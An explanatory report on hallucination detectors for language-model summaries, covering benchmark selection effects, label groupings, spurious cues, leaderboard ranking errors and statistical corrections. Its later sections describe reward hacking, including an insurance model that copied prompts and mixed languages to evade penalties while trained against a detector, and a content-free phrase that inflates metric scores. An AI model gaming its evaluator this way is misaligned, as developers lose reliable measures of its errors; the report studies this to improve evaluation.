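Most of the trained detectors score within a few points of chance in the FaithBench column, partly because of how the texts were chosen. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench* from the articles in Vectara's leaderboard and ten generators' summaries of them. Some of the articles were meant to trick the generators, such as passages that combine facts about two people in the same profession. The team then ran five detectors on the summaries: Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and two LLM judges based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They kept the 115 articles for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries.

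After removing articles that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sport, they had 75 articles with ten summaries each. (A preprint by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) describes a smaller version with 66 articles, so published scores for the same detector can differ slightly.)

Testing detectors only on texts where they disagree pushes their scores towards chance, even when the detectors are good. Suppose two detectors are each right on 90% of 1,000 texts and make independent errors. They are both right on 810 texts, both wrong on 10, and disagree on 180. When two yes-or-no verdicts disagree, exactly one is right, so the detectors' accuracies on those 180 texts must add up to 100%. In this example, each detector scores 50% on them, despite being 90% accurate on the full set.

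With five detectors, the constraint is looser because between one and four of them are right on any disputed text, so their average accuracy on these texts can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. FaithBench also kept all ten summaries of each article it selected, and up to three of them may be undisputed.

The argument applies directly only to the detectors used in the selection. A third detector that was also 90% accurate, with errors independent of the first two, would still be right on 162 of the 180 disputed texts. AlignScore and Bespoke-MiniCheck were not used to choose FaithBench's articles, yet they scored between 50.3% and 55.7%. They probably share many weaknesses with the detectors that were used, or the disputed summaries are hard for anything trained in a similar way. So FaithBench shows a real weakness on difficult summaries, but it doesn't show how common such summaries are in ordinary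 use. On the other three datasets, Bespoke-MiniCheck was right about 79% of the time after balancing the classes.

Small differences between detectors on FaithBench also mean little. Tamber and colleagues' version has 396 hallucinated summaries and 203 clean ones, which gives a margin of error of up to about four points for each detector. The true margin is probably wider, because ten summaries of the same article aren't independent tests.

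### The grey areas in FaithBench's labels

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages in the summaries and labeled each "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". "Unwanted" means a clear hallucination that contradicts the article or adds something neither supported nor true. "Benign" means a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports. "Questionable" means that readers could reasonably disagree about whether the passage is a hallucination. A summary with no marked passages is "consistent".

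Two or three people annotated each summary, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of annotators. After discussion, alpha was 0.749 for summaries labelled consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third class, and to 0.582 when questionable was the third class and benign was merged with consistent. Before discussion, alpha could be as low as 0, so independent annotators would agree less than the final figures indicate.

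To calculate a detector's balanced accuracy, researchers have to reduce these four labels to two. Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated, and benign and consistent ones as clean. Each benign summary that a strict faithfulness detector correctly flags therefore counts as a false alarm. Tamber and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping the benign and questionable summaries.

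The following table groups one set of verdicts from the LLM judge FaithJudge in different ways. The percentages come from Tamber and colleagues' published counts.

| Counted as hallucinated | Counted as clean | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Consistent | 81% | 87% | 84.0% |
| Unwanted, questionable | Benign, consistent | 78% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Unwanted, questionable, benign | Consistent | 72% | 87% | 79.4% |

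The choice of grouping changes the score by up to six points, even though the verdicts stay the same. FaithJudge flagged 57% of the questionable summaries and 40% of the benign ones, so it did not classify either kind consistently. Tamber and colleagues report a slightly lower score of 77.6% for the strictest grouping, on the 72 articles in their leaderboard.

Regrouping changes the trained detectors' scores much less. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.0% in Bao and colleagues' study and 52.6% in Tamber and colleagues', and no other trained detector that both teams tested on whole summaries differed by more than about three points. These detectors score low mainly because they get clear cases wrong. For nine of the 13 detectors in Bao and colleagues' error analysis, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had classified as consistent. Misses would somewhat outnumber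 false alarms anyway, because about two-thirds of the summaries counted as hallucinated.

### Showing a judge the annotators' work

FaithJudge improves on an ordinary LLM judge by using human labels when it judges a summary. In the FaithBench test, its prompt included the other nine summaries of the same article, along with the passages annotators had marked, the parts of the source those passages relate to, and the labels.

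The best version of FaithJudge, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, reached the 84.0% in the table above. With the better of two prompts that contain no annotations, the same model scored 68.8%. The gain from annotations depended heavily on the model. Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters rose from 53.4% to 71.9%, while Llama-3.1 with 8 billion scored about 61% with or without them. As the number of annotated examples in the prompt increased, FaithJudge caught more hallucinations but raised slightly more false alarms.

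Tamber and colleagues give an example in which the model Grok-3 summarized an article about a fire at a chemical plant in the Chinese city of Zhangzhou. The article calls the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic", but the summary calls it carcinogenic, and FaithJudge flagged the omission of "reportedly". It also flagged the statement that an earlier explosion caused no casualties, because the article says only that none were reported. Finally, it flagged the statement that the plant moved from Xiamen, because the plant was only planned for that city. This last flag is debatable, since the article says the local government decided to "relocate" the factory.

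The method also improved the judge outside FaithBench. On RAGTruth, the judge's balanced accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries, from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions, and from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

All these results depend on human annotations of other responses to the same source. This works for a leaderboard, where people can annotate a fixed set of articles once and then test any number of generators on it, but not for a company whose customers upload new documents every day. If each of 1,000 new articles needed nine annotated summaries, people would have to label 9,000 summaries before FaithJudge could check the first new one, and in that time they could have labelled the new summaries themselves.

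The 84.0% may also be too high for future generators. The ten summaries of each FaithBench article come from models of the same period, and if one model makes an error on an article, others are likely to make a similar one. Annotations of the other summaries can then show the judge almost exactly where the error is. They would help the judge less if a newer generator made an error about a different part of the article. The judge may also learn these annotators' habits from the examples, which would raise its agreement with their labels without making it better at finding hallucinations by anyone else's standard.

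### What detectors respond to

A detector can agree with human labels by relying on a feature that merely correlates with faithfulness in the test data. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, examined one such feature, "density", in 16 systems' summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. Density is high when a summary copies long stretches of the article word for word. Copied text is usually faithful, but density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

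The table shows how closely the scores of two trained detectors, FactCC and DAE, correlated with human ratings and with density. DAE checks whether the source supports each grammatical relation in the summary. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Detector | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
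| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Both detectors' scores correlated much more strongly with density, the measure of copying, than with the human ratings. Density alone correlated with the ratings about as strongly as DAE's scores did, and significantly more strongly than FactCC's. A perfect detector's scores would also correlate with density in this dataset, so the correlation doesn't prove that the detectors use copying as a cue. But a perfect detector's scores would correlate more strongly with the ratings.

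Better evidence comes from a case where the cue is unavailable. Durmus and colleagues tested how often each detector picked the more faithful of two systems. Across all pairs, DAE was right 80% of the time, FactCC 79% and density 81%. Among systems that people had rated as highly faithful and that copied little, DAE and FactCC both dropped to 38%, worse than guessing, and density dropped to 40%. This group contains only some of the 16 systems, so the figures rest on few pairs, but they matter because it includes the best generators of the time.

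The team also tried to train a detector not to rely on density. They gave it a second output that predicts density, and trained the network to predict faithfulness well but density poorly. Among the faithful systems that copied little, this detector was right 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the same network without the extra step. Its accuracy across all pairs rose from 78% to 85%.

Results from other datasets show that word overlap is unreliable. On one of the dialogue sets in *TRUE*, counting the words that the response shared with its source gave an AUROC of 0.864, better than the 11-billion-parameter NLI model's 0.826. On the paraphrase set, built from pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, the same count gave 0.511, while the NLI model reached 0.864.

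Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, proposed a more direct test, which is to change a summary in a way that can't affect its accuracy and check whether the score moves. They searched the summaries that each metric had ranked in its top fifth for frequent word pairs, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses". They then scored the phrase alone and when added to existing summaries. The phrase contains no factual claim, so any increase in the score is an error that a generator's developer could exploit on a leaderboard.

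Detectors that average sentence scores are easy to manipulate in this way. Suppose a summary has one supported sentence that scores 0.90 and one hallucinated sentence that scores 0.05. The mean is 0.475, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the summary. If the writer adds an empty but harmless sentence that scores 0.80, the mean rises to 0.58 and the summary passes with the hallucination still in it. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the mean would prevent this, but it would also cause the extra false alarms described earlier.

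### Newer tests, longer sources and other languages

In work from 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues trained a classifier on RAGTruth, and it did well on that dataset's test set. This suggests that small detectors can benefit from training on the dataset they will face, and that HHEM's modest score on RAGTruth is due at least partly to its design or training rather than the task. Because the test texts resembled the training data, the result doesn't show how the classifier would do on FaithBench.

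LLM judges do not always outperform trained detectors by much. On TRIVIA+'s human labels, the best judge scored only slightly higher than the fine-tuned model.

Faujdar and Kadvani's comparison shows how much a small detector's performance depends on the task. Their NLI model has 184 million parameters, runs on a laptop, and checks about four texts a second without a graphics card. The table shows AUROC on HaluEval's three tasks, with the source cut to 800 characters, for the model alone and after averaging its score with a measure of similarity in meaning.

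| Task | NLI model | NLI model with similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.795 | 0.873 |
| Dialogue | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Summarisation | 0.567 | 0.574 |

Honovich and colleagues concluded from *TRUE* that a single method can do well across tasks, but this holds only partly for this much smaller model. Splitting the source into chunks helps with summaries, but the AUROC is still lower than on the other two tasks. HaluEval's errors were also produced deliberately, so they may not resemble the errors that current generators make by accident.

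Most of these benchmarks use short sources. The middle half of FaithBench's articles are between 106 and 380 words long. The 2023 paper *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, which introduced a separate test set for long dialogue, reports that the examples in *TRUE* generally average fewer than 512 tokens. Even within that range, the AUROC of all three leading methods fell once the source exceeded 200 tokens, though two of them stayed above 0.825 on sources of more than 500. These results don't support using a detector on a 50-page contract, and the lower scores on TRIVIA+'s longer documents are a reason for caution.

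*TRUE* and the four datasets in Tamber and colleagues' comparison cover only English. Vectara's commercial HHEM-2.3 accepts 11 languages, but the open model's scores on English summaries don't show how well the commercial one works in the other ten. A user who needs to check German or Arabic text would first have to label a sample in that language.

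## Can a detector's flags give a hallucination rate or rank models?

The simplest way to estimate a generator's hallucination rate is to run a detector on its outputs and count the flags. That count includes the detector's false alarms and leaves out the hallucinations it missed. If p is the true rate, the measured rate is:

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term covers the hallucinated texts the detector catches, and the second covers the clean texts it wrongly flags. For the earlier example detector, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a true hallucination rate of 5% gives a flag rate of 0.04 + 0.095, or 13.5%.

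Grouping the terms in p gives an equivalent formula:

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

For the example detector, the measured rate is 10% + 0.7p, where p is the true rate. A generator that never hallucinated would still get a measured rate of 10%. When a third of the texts are hallucinated, misses and false alarms cancel out and the measured rate is correct. The detector overstates rates below a third and understates rates above it, so it measures a true rate of 60% as 52%.

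### When the order survives

If a detector is better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every generator, it ranks the generators correctly, apart from sampling error. But the differences between their measured rates are smaller than the true differences, by 30% for the example detector. It would measure true rates of 3% and 5% as 12.1% and 13.5%. The second generator hallucinates 67% more often than the first, but its measured rate is only 12% higher.

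The fraction of each gap that remains is twice the detector's balanced accuracy minus 1. Tamber and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 64.4% for HHEM-2.1-Open on the RAGTruth summaries, so it would shrink gaps there by 71%. Bespoke-MiniCheck, at 79.4%, would shrink them by 41%, and GPT-4o with its better prompt, at 85.1%, by 30%.

Smaller gaps take more texts to detect. To distinguish true rates of 3% and 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, a researcher with error-free labels needs about 740 texts from each generator, if the two samples are independent. With the example detector, the researcher needs about 4,400 from each, because the gap between the flag rates is smaller than the gap between the true rates, and false alarms add noise.

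### How the order reverses

Suppose model A has a true hallucination rate of 3% and model B has one of 5%. The detector's sensitivity is 80% for both, but its specificity is 90% on A's texts and 95% on B's.

| | True rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 2.4% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Model B | 5% | 4.0% | 4.75% | 8.75% |

The worse model, B, now looks better. A difference in specificity much smaller than five points is enough to reverse the ranking, because B's flag rate would equal A's if the specificity for B were about 91.5%. Sensitivity matters less when hallucinations are rare. With a specificity of 90% for both models, the detector's sensitivity to B's hallucinations would have to fall from 80% to 52% before the flag rates were equal.

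Testing on more texts doesn't fix the problem. With 7,700 texts per model, the margin of error on each measured rate is less than one percentage point, so the wrong order would look statistically secure.

A detector's specificity might differ between generators for several reasons. One is that some detectors, such as FactCC and DAE, seem to give higher scores to copied text. Such a detector will raise fewer false alarms on a generator that copies whole sentences from the source than on one that rewords them accurately.

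Text length also affects the measured rate. The claim-by-claim detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged about a third of clean texts with twenty claims, but it would wrongly flag only about 10% of clean texts with five. A generator that writes longer summaries therefore gets a higher measured rate even if it is just as faithful.

Generators also differ in how often they add true details. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues report that 21% of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's summaries contained a benign addition and nothing worse, compared with 8% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Claude-3.5-Sonnet tied for third among the ten generators when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but came seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too. Seventh is the right rank if the goal is a strict faithfulness rate, but if only harmful errors matter, a detector that flags benign additions raises many more false alarms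 on Claude-3.5-Sonnet than on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Three generators under different labellers

The 900 labelled answers from Valjakka and colleagues show these effects on real text. The table uses the published error counts to compare each generator's hallucination rate under the annotator's factual-correctness labels with its rates under automatic labellers.

| Labeller | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
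|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| NLI model, threshold 0.5 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| NLI model, best threshold (0.01) | 58.0% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual prompt | 22.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 35.7% | 44.3% | 52.3% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the NLI model flags nearly every answer. Its specificity is between 6% and 7% for every generator, so the error rates are about equal and the generators stay in the same order. But the 13-point gap between Gemma and Mistral shrinks to one point, or three answers out of 300, which is too small to rank the generators with confidence.

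Lowering the threshold to 0.01 greatly improves the NLI model's agreement with the annotator on individual answers, but it reverses the ranking. At that threshold, specificity is 51% on Gemma's answers and 77% on Mistral's, while sensitivity is 73% and 63% respectively. Both differences make Gemma look worse and Mistral look better. A threshold chosen to agree with human labels on individual texts can therefore still be bad for ranking models.

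Using Llama-3-8B as the judge also reversed the ranking, mainly because it caught 49% of Gemma's hallucinated answers but only 24% of Mistral's.

GPT-5.4 ranks the generators correctly but exaggerates the gap between Gemma's and Mistral's hallucination rates, from 13 points to 21. Its specificity is 91% on Gemma's answers and 73% on Mistral's, so it raises the most false alarms on Mistral, the generator that hallucinates most. Differences in specificity can therefore widen a true gap as well as hide or reverse it. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates are the closest, each within 2.3 points of the annotator's rate.

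The short references make this a harsh test for an NLI model, and a detector checking summaries against whole articles should do better. Three generators are also too few to show how often a detector would reverse a longer ranking.

### The first Vectara leaderboard

Vectara introduced HHEM in late 2023, according to a Hugging Face guide (2024). The company launched its leaderboard that year with HHEM-1.0 and about a thousand articles. Tamber and colleagues list BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail among the sources. The median article length was about 217 words, and a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer. Vectara left out articles with explicit or objectionable content because a generator might refuse to summarise them, and it counted responses of five words or fewer as refusals.

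Vectara changed the detector while the leaderboard was running. It announced HHEM-2.0, which could handle longer texts and three languages, in April 2024, and it relaunched the leaderboard with HHEM-2.1. A new version can change a generator's measured rate even if its summaries stay the same, so rates from different periods aren't directly comparable.

It's also unclear which version produced some of the published rates. Tamber and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leaderboard relied on HHEM-2.1-Open. But in its comparison of the open and commercial detectors, Vectara says the leaderboard uses the commercial one.

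### The replacement

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles. Its main stated reasons were that the best models had clustered at the top of the old ranking and that newer models could handle longer inputs. The table compares the old and new articles.

| | First leaderboard | New leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | Median about 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
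| Content | Mainly news, encyclopedia and fact-checking passages | Ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Difficulty | Some passages meant to trick generators | 3,792 low-complexity and 3,939 high-complexity articles |

One of the harder passages, from a reference manual for an electronic device, explains how the voltages on the device's pins determine how it starts up. Under the new prompt, the generator must use only the passage, make no inferences, and keep the summary to at most 20% of the passage's length. If it can't summarise the passage, it must reply with a set sentence saying so.

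The leaderboard calculates the hallucination rate only on the articles that a generator summarised, so a generator can lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. Suppose a generator would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles but refuses 50 of the hardest, including 25 on which it would have hallucinated. Its measured rate, with a perfect detector, falls from 10% to 7.9%. Vectara publishes an answer rate next to the hallucination rate for this reason, and its launch chart of the best 25 models included only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

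At launch, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several larger and more capable models did much worse, including Gemini-3-Pro at 13.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, all above 10%. These results are from late 2025, and labs have since released newer models. The public repository for the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, last updated in May 2026, lists HHEM-2.3 as the detector and covers more than 100 models.

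Vectara says the rates are higher on the new articles because those articles are harder. This is plausible, but longer and more technical articles may also be harder for the detector to judge. If a generator's true hallucination rate stayed at 5% and the detector's sensitivity at 80%, a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% would raise the measured rate from 8.75% to 13.5%. The same problem affects Vectara's findings that hallucination rates rise with an article's length and complexity. Separating the two explanations would require human labels on the new articles, and the launch announcement reports none.

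The launch figures put some limits on the detector's errors. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's measured rate of 3.3% includes any false alarms, so at most 3.3% of its summaries were wrongly flagged. If its true rate is below 10%, HHEM's specificity on its summaries must be above 96%. For false alarms alone to explain Gemini-3-Pro's 13.6%, specificity on that model's summaries would have to be about 86%. A ten-point difference is possible, since GPT-5.4's specificity differed by 18 points between Gemma and Mistral, but it would be large, so Gemini-3-Pro probably adds more unsupported material than Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The order of two models with rates of, say, 10.5% and 11.5% is much less certain.

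A low measured rate does not limit how many hallucinations the detector could have missed. HHEM-2.1-Open caught only about 30% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth. If the commercial version misses a similar share, true rates could be far higher than the published ones.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the detector, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending HHEM and a paid tool for correcting hallucinations. High rates for well-known models help advertise both. This isn't evidence that Vectara manipulated the ranking, but outsiders have limited ways to check it because the articles are private and HHEM-2.3 is closed. Keeping the articles private does prevent developers from training their models on them.

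### Does the leaderboard match a human ranking?

The best evidence for the leaderboard comes from FaithBench, whose ten generators had all appeared on the leaderboard's first version. Bao and colleagues list the generators in leaderboard order, with the hallucination rate their annotators found for each.

| Leaderboard place | Generator | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable |
|---|---|---|---|
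| 1 | GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% |
| 3 | Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% | 54.7% |
| 4 | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| 5 | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| 6 | Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% |
| 7 | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| 8 | Phi-3-mini-4k | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| 9 | Command-R | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| 10 | Mistral-7B | 69.3% | 77.3% |

Spearman's rank correlation between the leaderboard and the human labels is about 0.90 when questionable summaries count as hallucinated, and about 0.86 when only unwanted ones do. The leaderboard puts five of the 45 pairs of generators in the wrong order on the broader count and six on the narrower one, with one tie in each.

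A detector can make many errors on summaries that detectors label differently and still rank generators fairly well over a larger and easier set. HHEM was barely better than chance at classifying individual FaithBench summaries, but the leaderboard's ranking is based on about a thousand articles, most of which FaithBench left out because the detectors' labels differed less on them.

The correlation is encouraging but imprecise. If the ten generators were a random sample of all generators, the 95% confidence interval around 0.90 would be roughly 0.6 to 0.98. The human rates are also uncertain, because each comes from 75 summaries and has a margin of error of about 11 points. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo on unwanted hallucinations is a difference of three summaries. In the preprint by Bao and colleagues, which used fewer articles, the correlation for unwanted hallucinations was 0.90 rather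 than 0.86.

The researchers also warn that their ranking may not hold for articles outside FaithBench. The ten generators were fairly easy to rank because their human-annotated hallucination rates ranged from 53% to 84% on the broader count. The differences between today's leading models are probably smaller.

The comparison by Tamber and colleagues was less favourable, with 16 of 45 pairs of models in the opposite order. The studies may disagree because they combined the annotators' labels differently and because the leaderboard's results changed over time. Vectara employees worked on both studies, so neither is an independent check on the company's ranking.

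Automatic leaderboards also rank the same models differently. Galileo's Hallucination Index, which uses GPT-4o as its judge, ranked Claude-3.5-Sonnet first among the proprietary models, but Vectara's leaderboard ranked it below GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Flash.

### Working back to the true rate

A researcher who knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity can solve the measured-rate formula for p. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

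p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example detector, a measured rate of 13.5% gives an estimate of (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 5%. The estimator also corrects the reversed ranking if each model's rate is calculated with that model's own specificity. Model A's rate changes from 12.1% to 3%, and model B's changes from 8.75% to 5%.

The estimator assumes that the sensitivity and specificity are correct for the texts being evaluated. If a researcher applies model A's specificity of 90% to model B, B's corrected rate is −1.8%, which is impossible. A negative result can also occur by chance when the true rate is close to zero, and researchers usually report it as zero.

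Correcting every generator's rate with the same sensitivity and specificity can't change the ranking, because the correction shifts and stretches all the rates in the same way. It can even make the rates less accurate. In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, the NLI model with a threshold of 0.01 had an overall sensitivity of 70% and an overall specificity of 63%. The table shows the rates for all three generators after correction with those two figures.

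| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38% | 45% | 51% |
| NLI model, uncorrected | 58% | 55% | 43% |
| NLI model, corrected | 63% | 53% | 18% |

The corrected rates average 45%, the same as the annotator's, so the correction works for the three generators combined. But the correction leaves the order of the generators reversed and widens the false gap between Gemma and Mistral from 15 points to 45.

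### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The researcher runs the detector on a large set of texts, has people label a random sample from the same population, and measures how far the detector's rate is off in that sample:

corrected rate = detector's rate on the large set + (human rate − detector's rate) in the labelled sample

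Suppose the detector flags 13.5% of a large set of texts. In a sample of 1,000 of these texts, it flags 135, while people find hallucinations in 50. The detector's rate is 8.5 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate for the full set is 13.5% − 8.5%, or 5%.

The method works even with a poor detector, although the estimate is less precise. It requires a random sample of the texts whose hallucination rate the researcher wants to know, so FaithBench's articles, which were chosen to be difficult, would be unsuitable for correcting Vectara's leaderboard.

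A tuned version of prediction-powered inference gives the detector less weight when its flags predict the human labels poorly. It starts with the hallucination rate that humans found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the detector's flag rates on the large set and on the sample. For example, if the detector flags 13.5% of the large set but 15% of the sample, the sample probably has a slightly higher hallucination rate than the large set, so the method lowers the estimate a little.

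The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the example detector when people label 1,000 random texts and the detector also scores 7,700 others.

| Method | True rate 5% | True rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 points | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.9 points | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 points | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±1.2 points | ±2.3 points |

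At a true hallucination rate of 5%, both the Rogan–Gladen estimator and the basic version of prediction-powered inference do worse than using the human labels alone. Most of the Rogan–Gladen margin of error comes from uncertainty about specificity, since a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate by about 1.4 points. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference does slightly better than human labels alone. It gives the detector a weight of about a quarter, and the 7,700 detector scores help about as much as 210 extra human labels would.

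At a rate of 40%, the detector helps more, and its scores, with tuning, are worth about 790 extra labels. A better detector would help at either rate.

The uncorrected rate has a smaller margin of error than any of these, but that margin covers only sampling error. With 7,700 texts and a true rate of 5%, the detector gives a rate of 13.5% with a margin of 0.8 points, so the whole interval is well above the true rate.

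The Rogan–Gladen estimator remains useful when no random sample is available. A researcher can estimate sensitivity from hallucinated texts and specificity from clean texts, in any proportion, then apply both estimates to texts with a different base rate. This reduces the labeling needed when hallucinations are rare, because the researcher can collect more of them than a random sample would contain. But it works only if the detector's error rates are the same on the new texts, and the results for Gemma and Mistral show that this assumption can fail badly between generators.

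Ranking models reliably takes a labelled sample from each one. For 100 models and 1,000 labels per model, people would have to read 100,000 summaries, close to the workload that detectors were supposed to avoid. A company could instead use the public leaderboard only to choose three models to test, then have people label a few hundred of each model's summaries of the company's own documents.

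## What happens when the detector that grades a system also trains it?

Methods for correcting a measured rate assume that the detector played no part in producing the texts. But many developers use detectors to throw out flagged drafts, pick the best-scoring version of a system, or train a generator to score well. The measured rate then improves partly because the process favours texts whose hallucinations the detector misses.

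### Filtering drafts

Filtering is the mildest case because it leaves the generator unchanged. For example, a company might generate 1,000 drafts, 30% of them hallucinated, and publish only those that the example detector (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) doesn't flag.

| | Drafts | Flagged and discarded | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Clean | 700 | 70 | 630 |
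| Total | 1,000 | 310 | 690 |

Of the 690 published texts, 60 (8.7%) are hallucinated. If the company checks these texts with the same detector, it measures a rate of 0%, because it has already removed every text the detector flags.

The filter is useful, since it cuts the true rate by more than two-thirds, but the measured rate of 0% doesn't show how well it works. A program that flagged one draft in ten at random would also produce a measured rate of 0%, while the true rate stayed at 30%. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help either, because with the detector's original sensitivity and specificity it turns 0% into −14%.

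Redrafting until an answer passes the detector is riskier on difficult prompts. If 90% of the drafts for a prompt are hallucinated, each draft has an 18% chance of being hallucinated and passing, and a 9% chance of being clean and passing, so the answer that finally passes has a two-in-three chance of being hallucinated.

### What training adds

In reinforcement learning, a generator writes many outputs, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward comes from a detector, the generator learns to avoid errors the detector catches. The reward doesn't penalize errors the detector misses, and if those errors raise the score, the generator learns to make them more often.

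Once a system is trained against the detector, the detector's earlier accuracy no longer applies. Suppose that 24 of every 100 drafts contain invented names, which the detector always catches, and another six contain subtle changes of meaning, which it always misses. Its sensitivity is 80%. If training removes all the invented names and changes nothing else, the true error rate improves from 30% to 6%, but the detector's sensitivity to the remaining errors is 0%. If the subtle errors instead rose to 10% during training, the measured rate would be the same.

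A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing what its developers wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

### An insurance model trained against HHEM

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran into reward hacking several times while training a language model for insurance. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector HHEM as both "the primary evaluation metric and a proxy for reward signals". HHEM measured a hallucination rate of 2.8% for the open model Qwen3-32B and 0.6% for INS-S1-32B, the insurance model Ant Group built on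 it.

Each of the first three versions of the reward led to a new problem, and the team added a penalty for it.

| Version | Added to the reward | Problem that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A score based on HHEM | The model copied text from the prompt word for word |
| 2 | Penalty for copied word sequences | It mixed Chinese and English, which got around the check for copying |
| 3 | Penalty for mixing languages | It repeated the same structural patterns |
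| 4 | Penalty for repetition | None reported |

A reader could easily see all three problems. A subtle factual error that HHEM misses is much harder to notice, and none of the penalties in the table would discourage it.

It's unclear how much of the reward came from HHEM. An appendix describes the penalties, while the main text describes a different judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, which scored open-ended answers for factuality, professionalism and expression. The paper doesn't explain how the two are related. Other training may also account for much of the fall to 0.6%. On a smaller model, fine-tuning on examples designed to reduce hallucination raised a factuality score from 74.8 to 88.4.

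If HHEM still caught 30% of hallucinations, as the open version did on RAGTruth, a measured rate of 0.6% would mean that at most 2% of the outputs were hallucinated. Training against HHEM makes that estimate unreliable, because the remaining hallucinations are likely to be ones it misses.

The paper also reports a double-blind comparison on real customer queries, in which the factuality rate was 92.5% for Ant Group's model and 89.6% for a Qwen model of the same size. This supports the claim that the training produced a better insurance assistant. But it doesn't check the 0.6% figure, because it tested the 235-billion-parameter version, and both models had been fine-tuned further on business data.

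### Training a summariser on entailment

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence of what a detector reward does, because people rated the trained model's summaries. Training started with an 11-billion-parameter model that already summarised BBC articles in one sentence. The 11-billion-parameter NLI model that did best in *TRUE* supplied the reward and later graded the results.

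The total reward for a summary was:

(1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × log(P₀ / P₁)

P(entailment) is the detector's probability that the article supports the summary. P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities that the original and the trained summariser give to that summary. The second term keeps the summariser close to its starting point by penalising summaries that training has made much more likely. A larger α keeps it closer.

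The table compares the original summariser with two trained ones, along with a simpler method that removed unsupported summaries from the original training data. (The two trained versions also differ in how randomly they choose words.)

| | Original | Filtered data | Trained, α = 0.2 | Trained, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, NLI detector | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Score from Q² | 41.1 | 43.0 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
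| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers the main points, according to people | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

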